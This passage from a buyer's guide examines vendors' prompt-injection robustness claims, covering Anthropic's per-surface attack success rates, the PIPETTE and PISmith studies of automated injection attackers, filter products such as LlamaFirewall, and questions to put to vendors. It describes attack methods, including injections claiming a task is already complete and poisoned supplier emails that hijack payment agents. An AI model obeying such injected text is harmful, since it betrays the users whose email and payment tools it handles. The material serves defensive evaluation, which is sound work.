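It would have been truthful for Anthropic to advertise 0.5% for the browser or for a competitor to quote 62.8%. The surfaces are also hard to compare because each was tested with its own attacks. Anthropic describes the tool-use attacks as relatively simple for current models, so the 9.6% may make that surface look safer than it is.

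The safeguards helped most in the browser. When the model operated a computer, they made no clear difference to an attacker with 200 attempts. The apparent rise in the attacker's success rate, from 50.0% to 57.1%, comes from one scenario, in which one of the 200 attempts worked.

Ordinary settings can change the result. Turning reasoning off raised the single-attempt attack success rate without safeguards from 7.0% to 17.4% in coding, but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. A company that turns reasoning off should therefore ask the vendor for results with it off.

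Opus 4.8 was also generally easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 on every surface except the browser. In tool use, the attack success rate within 100 attempts rose from 6.0% to 9.6%. The single-attempt rate rose from 0.46% to 7.14% in computer use without safeguards, and from 0.43% to 2.09% in coding with safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged a "slight regression" in coding. An almost fivefold rise is more than slight, though readers can check this only because Anthropic published both sets of figures. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.8 offered a better trade-off between robustness and false alarms, but the card's section on injection gives no false-alarm rate, so a buyer cannot judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

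Opus 5 reversed most of the losses in coding and computer use. Without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded about 0.5% of the time in each. A company considering Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, should ask for the same breakdown rather than assume that Opus 5's results still apply. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 reflect a combination of two models because some requests went to Opus 4.8, so a buyer should check whether its own service would also send some requests there.

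Figures from successive reports are not comparable when the tests differ. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards in an earlier browser test, and 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in a later one. The later test used stronger attacks and more complex websites, so the higher rate does not mean that the newer model is weaker.

### Why a large number of attacks is weak evidence

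Some vendors support their claims with the number of attacks they have found and trained against. A large number may mean the vendor found many different weaknesses, or the same one many times.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training data from two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each attacker's injections, and tested both copies against three kinds of attack absent from the training data.

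The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection had an attack success rate of 47.5% against the most successful of the three, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. He and colleagues think the larger collection contained too little variety. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns more rewards by repeating the trick in new words. Both tools have a check meant to encourage variety, but it measures differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences.

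The experiment is small. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the two rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. The researchers had also chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against the unprotected model. They ran the comparison in four settings, using two models and two training methods:

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
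|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct behaviour | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying correct behaviour | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. Even 19 and 11 out of 40, treated as separate samples, are too close for the usual test of statistical significance, so the results do not establish that training on more attacks weakens a model. But a larger collection does not always produce a stronger defence, so a vendor's attack count is weak evidence by itself.

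PIPETTE, the system built by He and colleagues, sorts successful injections by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new technique. It then trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. A buyer can ask a vendor to break down successful injections by technique, and to provide results on techniques left out of training.

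The same experiment also shows why a buyer needs to ask how well a defended model still does ordinary tasks. Training Llama 3.1 8B to copy correct behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40.2% to 15.5%, so part of the model's resistance to attacks may have come from doing less. PIPETTE avoided this loss on Qwen3-4B, which completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks before training and 65.0% after.

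*PISmith* (2026), the paper on one of the two attackers, gives another reason to ask how a vendor tested its defence. Every fixed attack the paper compared failed against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, while PISmith, which learned from its results, reached a success rate of 95%. The fixed attacks had one attempt each, but the paper also reports PISmith's success rate within ten attempts, so extra attempts may explain part of the difference.

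### What the main developers disclose

VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures in spring 2026 and found that no two used the same measurements. OpenAI has since published much more. The table combines VentureBeat's findings on Google and Meta with later reports from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Developer and product | Published result | Repeated attempts | Safeguards on and off |
|---|---|---|---|
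| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Separate rates for coding, operating a computer and the browser, plus Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 200 | Yes, except on Gray Swan's benchmark |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | An average on GPT-Red's attacks, plus Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15, on Gray Swan's benchmark | Gray Swan result with safeguards on |
| Google, Gemini 3 | A claim of increased resistance, with no rate | No | No |
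| Meta, LlamaFirewall | A rate on AgentDojo for its filters, not for a model | No | Yes |

OpenAI's only injection result for GPT-5.5 was a score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. GPT-5.4 had scored 0.998. The failure rate therefore rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI did not describe this as a regression. Sol scored almost the same as GPT-5.5, 96.23%, on GPT-Red's attacks, but the two tests differ, so a buyer cannot use these scores to judge whether Sol improved.

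VentureBeat fairly argues that Anthropic's 31.5% is the most solid evidence in the comparison, even though it looks like a liability. A buyer who chose the lowest published rate would favour whichever vendor ran the easiest test, and would give vendors a reason to stop publishing bad results. However, VentureBeat describes the browser test as using an attacker that adapted in real time, whereas the red-teamers had adapted their attacks to Opus 4.7, so even a careful comparison needs checking against the developer's own document.

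Live attackers also targeted Opus 4.8 in a one-week contest with prizes. They did not know which model they were attacking, and Anthropic switched off its own extra safeguards. The contest was a better test against attackers who adapt than the reused browser attacks were, although it covered only 12 scenarios. Anthropic was still preparing the equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it released that model.

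### Claims by sellers of filters

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He recommends looking for sellers who understand how their products reduce the risk, and is wary of products that block known bad phrases. He also writes that security teams need to know that no product can remove the residual risk.

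LlamaFirewall, Meta's freely available set of filters, combines a classifier that looks for malicious text with a second model that checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. According to VentureBeat, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. Meta's figures are useful because they include the rate without the filters, but they come from a public benchmark, and other filters that did well on its fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones.

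A filter's benefit also depends on the model behind it:

remaining attack success rate = (share of attacks the model would obey) × (share of those that the filter misses)

A vendor that advertises a 99% detection rate has usually measured it over all the attacks in a test, most of which the best models of 2026 already ignore. The buyer needs to know the filter's detection rate on the attacks that still succeed against those models, which may be the hardest to recognise.

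Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.8, which are mainly detectors that examine the model's internal state, worked much better in some settings than in others. Single-attempt attack success rates with and without them suggest that roughly 2% of otherwise successful attacks still worked in the browser, 30% in coding and 72% when the model operated a computer. Safeguards can also improve a great deal between versions. Anthropic's earlier browser safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that a 1% rate was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

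A filter that catches an attack can still disrupt the assistant's work. If it discards the whole email, the assistant also loses any genuine invoice in it. A criminal with access to a supplier's mailbox could add an obvious injection to its emails and prevent the supplier from being paid. The vendor should explain what happens to a document after the filter flags it.

### Questions for a buyer

The purchasing company could put these questions to any vendor of a model, agent or filter:

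| Question | What a useful answer would include |
|---|---|
| Which surface did you test? | Results for an agent that reads email and calls payment tools, not an average that includes coding |
| How many attempts did attackers have? | Rates for one attempt and for many, and the number of scenarios broken at least once |
| Did the attackers adapt? | Attacks revised against this version of the product, with its safeguards on |
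| Who ran the test? | Who wrote the attacks, who paid, and whether the vendor had trained on attacks from the same source |
| Which safeguards were on? | Results with and without them, and written confirmation of which ones the company will receive |
| How often does the defence block harmless content? | The share of genuine invoices and emails it would block |
| How much ordinary work does the agent still complete? | Completion rates with and without the defence, both normally and under attack |
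| What happens after an attack succeeds? | What the agent could still do, who would be alerted and how quickly someone could stop it |

VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a surface as untested if the vendor has published no rate for it, and to require vendors to test with adaptive attackers and outside testers. Buyers should also ask for new results whenever the vendor changes the model, because Opus 4.8 was generally easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 on every surface except the browser.

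VentureBeat also recommends that each company test its own agent before using it and set a pass threshold. This is worthwhile because the company's standing instructions, permissions and documents differ from the vendor's. But a small test can reveal a weakness much more easily than it can rule one out. By the same calculation as for the 129 browser scenarios, if no attack succeeded in 30 random scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The company would need 299 scenarios without a successful attack to bring that upper bound below 1%.

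A vendor can answer the last question only in part, because the damage depends on the tools and permissions the customer gives the agent. The vendor can explain what its product logs, how the customer can shut the agent down and how soon it tells customers about a new attack. TechRepublic recommends that the application check every tool call against the user's authorisation, and that a person approve all payments and data exports. But frequent requests lead to careless approvals, so the customer would do better to reserve approval for large or unusual payments.
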